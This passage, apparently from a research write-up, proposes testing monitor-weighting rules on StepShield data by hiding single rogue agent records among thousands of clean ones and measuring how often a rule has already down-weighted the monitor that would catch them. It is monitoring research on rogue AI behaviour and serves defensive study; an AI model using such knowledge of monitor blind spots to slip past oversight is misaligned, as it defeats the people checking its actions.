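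Researchers could run a first test with existing data. StepShield's largest test collection has 7,296 clean records and 639 rogue ones. An experimenter could shuffle all the clean records, insert one rogue record at a random point, and apply several weighting rules to the same pool of monitors throughout the sequence. Doing this once for each rogue record would give 639 sequences, with events almost as rare as in the running example. The results would show how often each rule had already reduced the right monitor's weight too far for its warning to affect the decision.

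The clean records would be the same in every sequence, so the results would depend heavily on how closely those records resemble ordinary work. The experimenter would also need to vary the false-alarm rate, since a rule that works for a monitor with a rate of 0.9% may fail for one with a rate of 36%.
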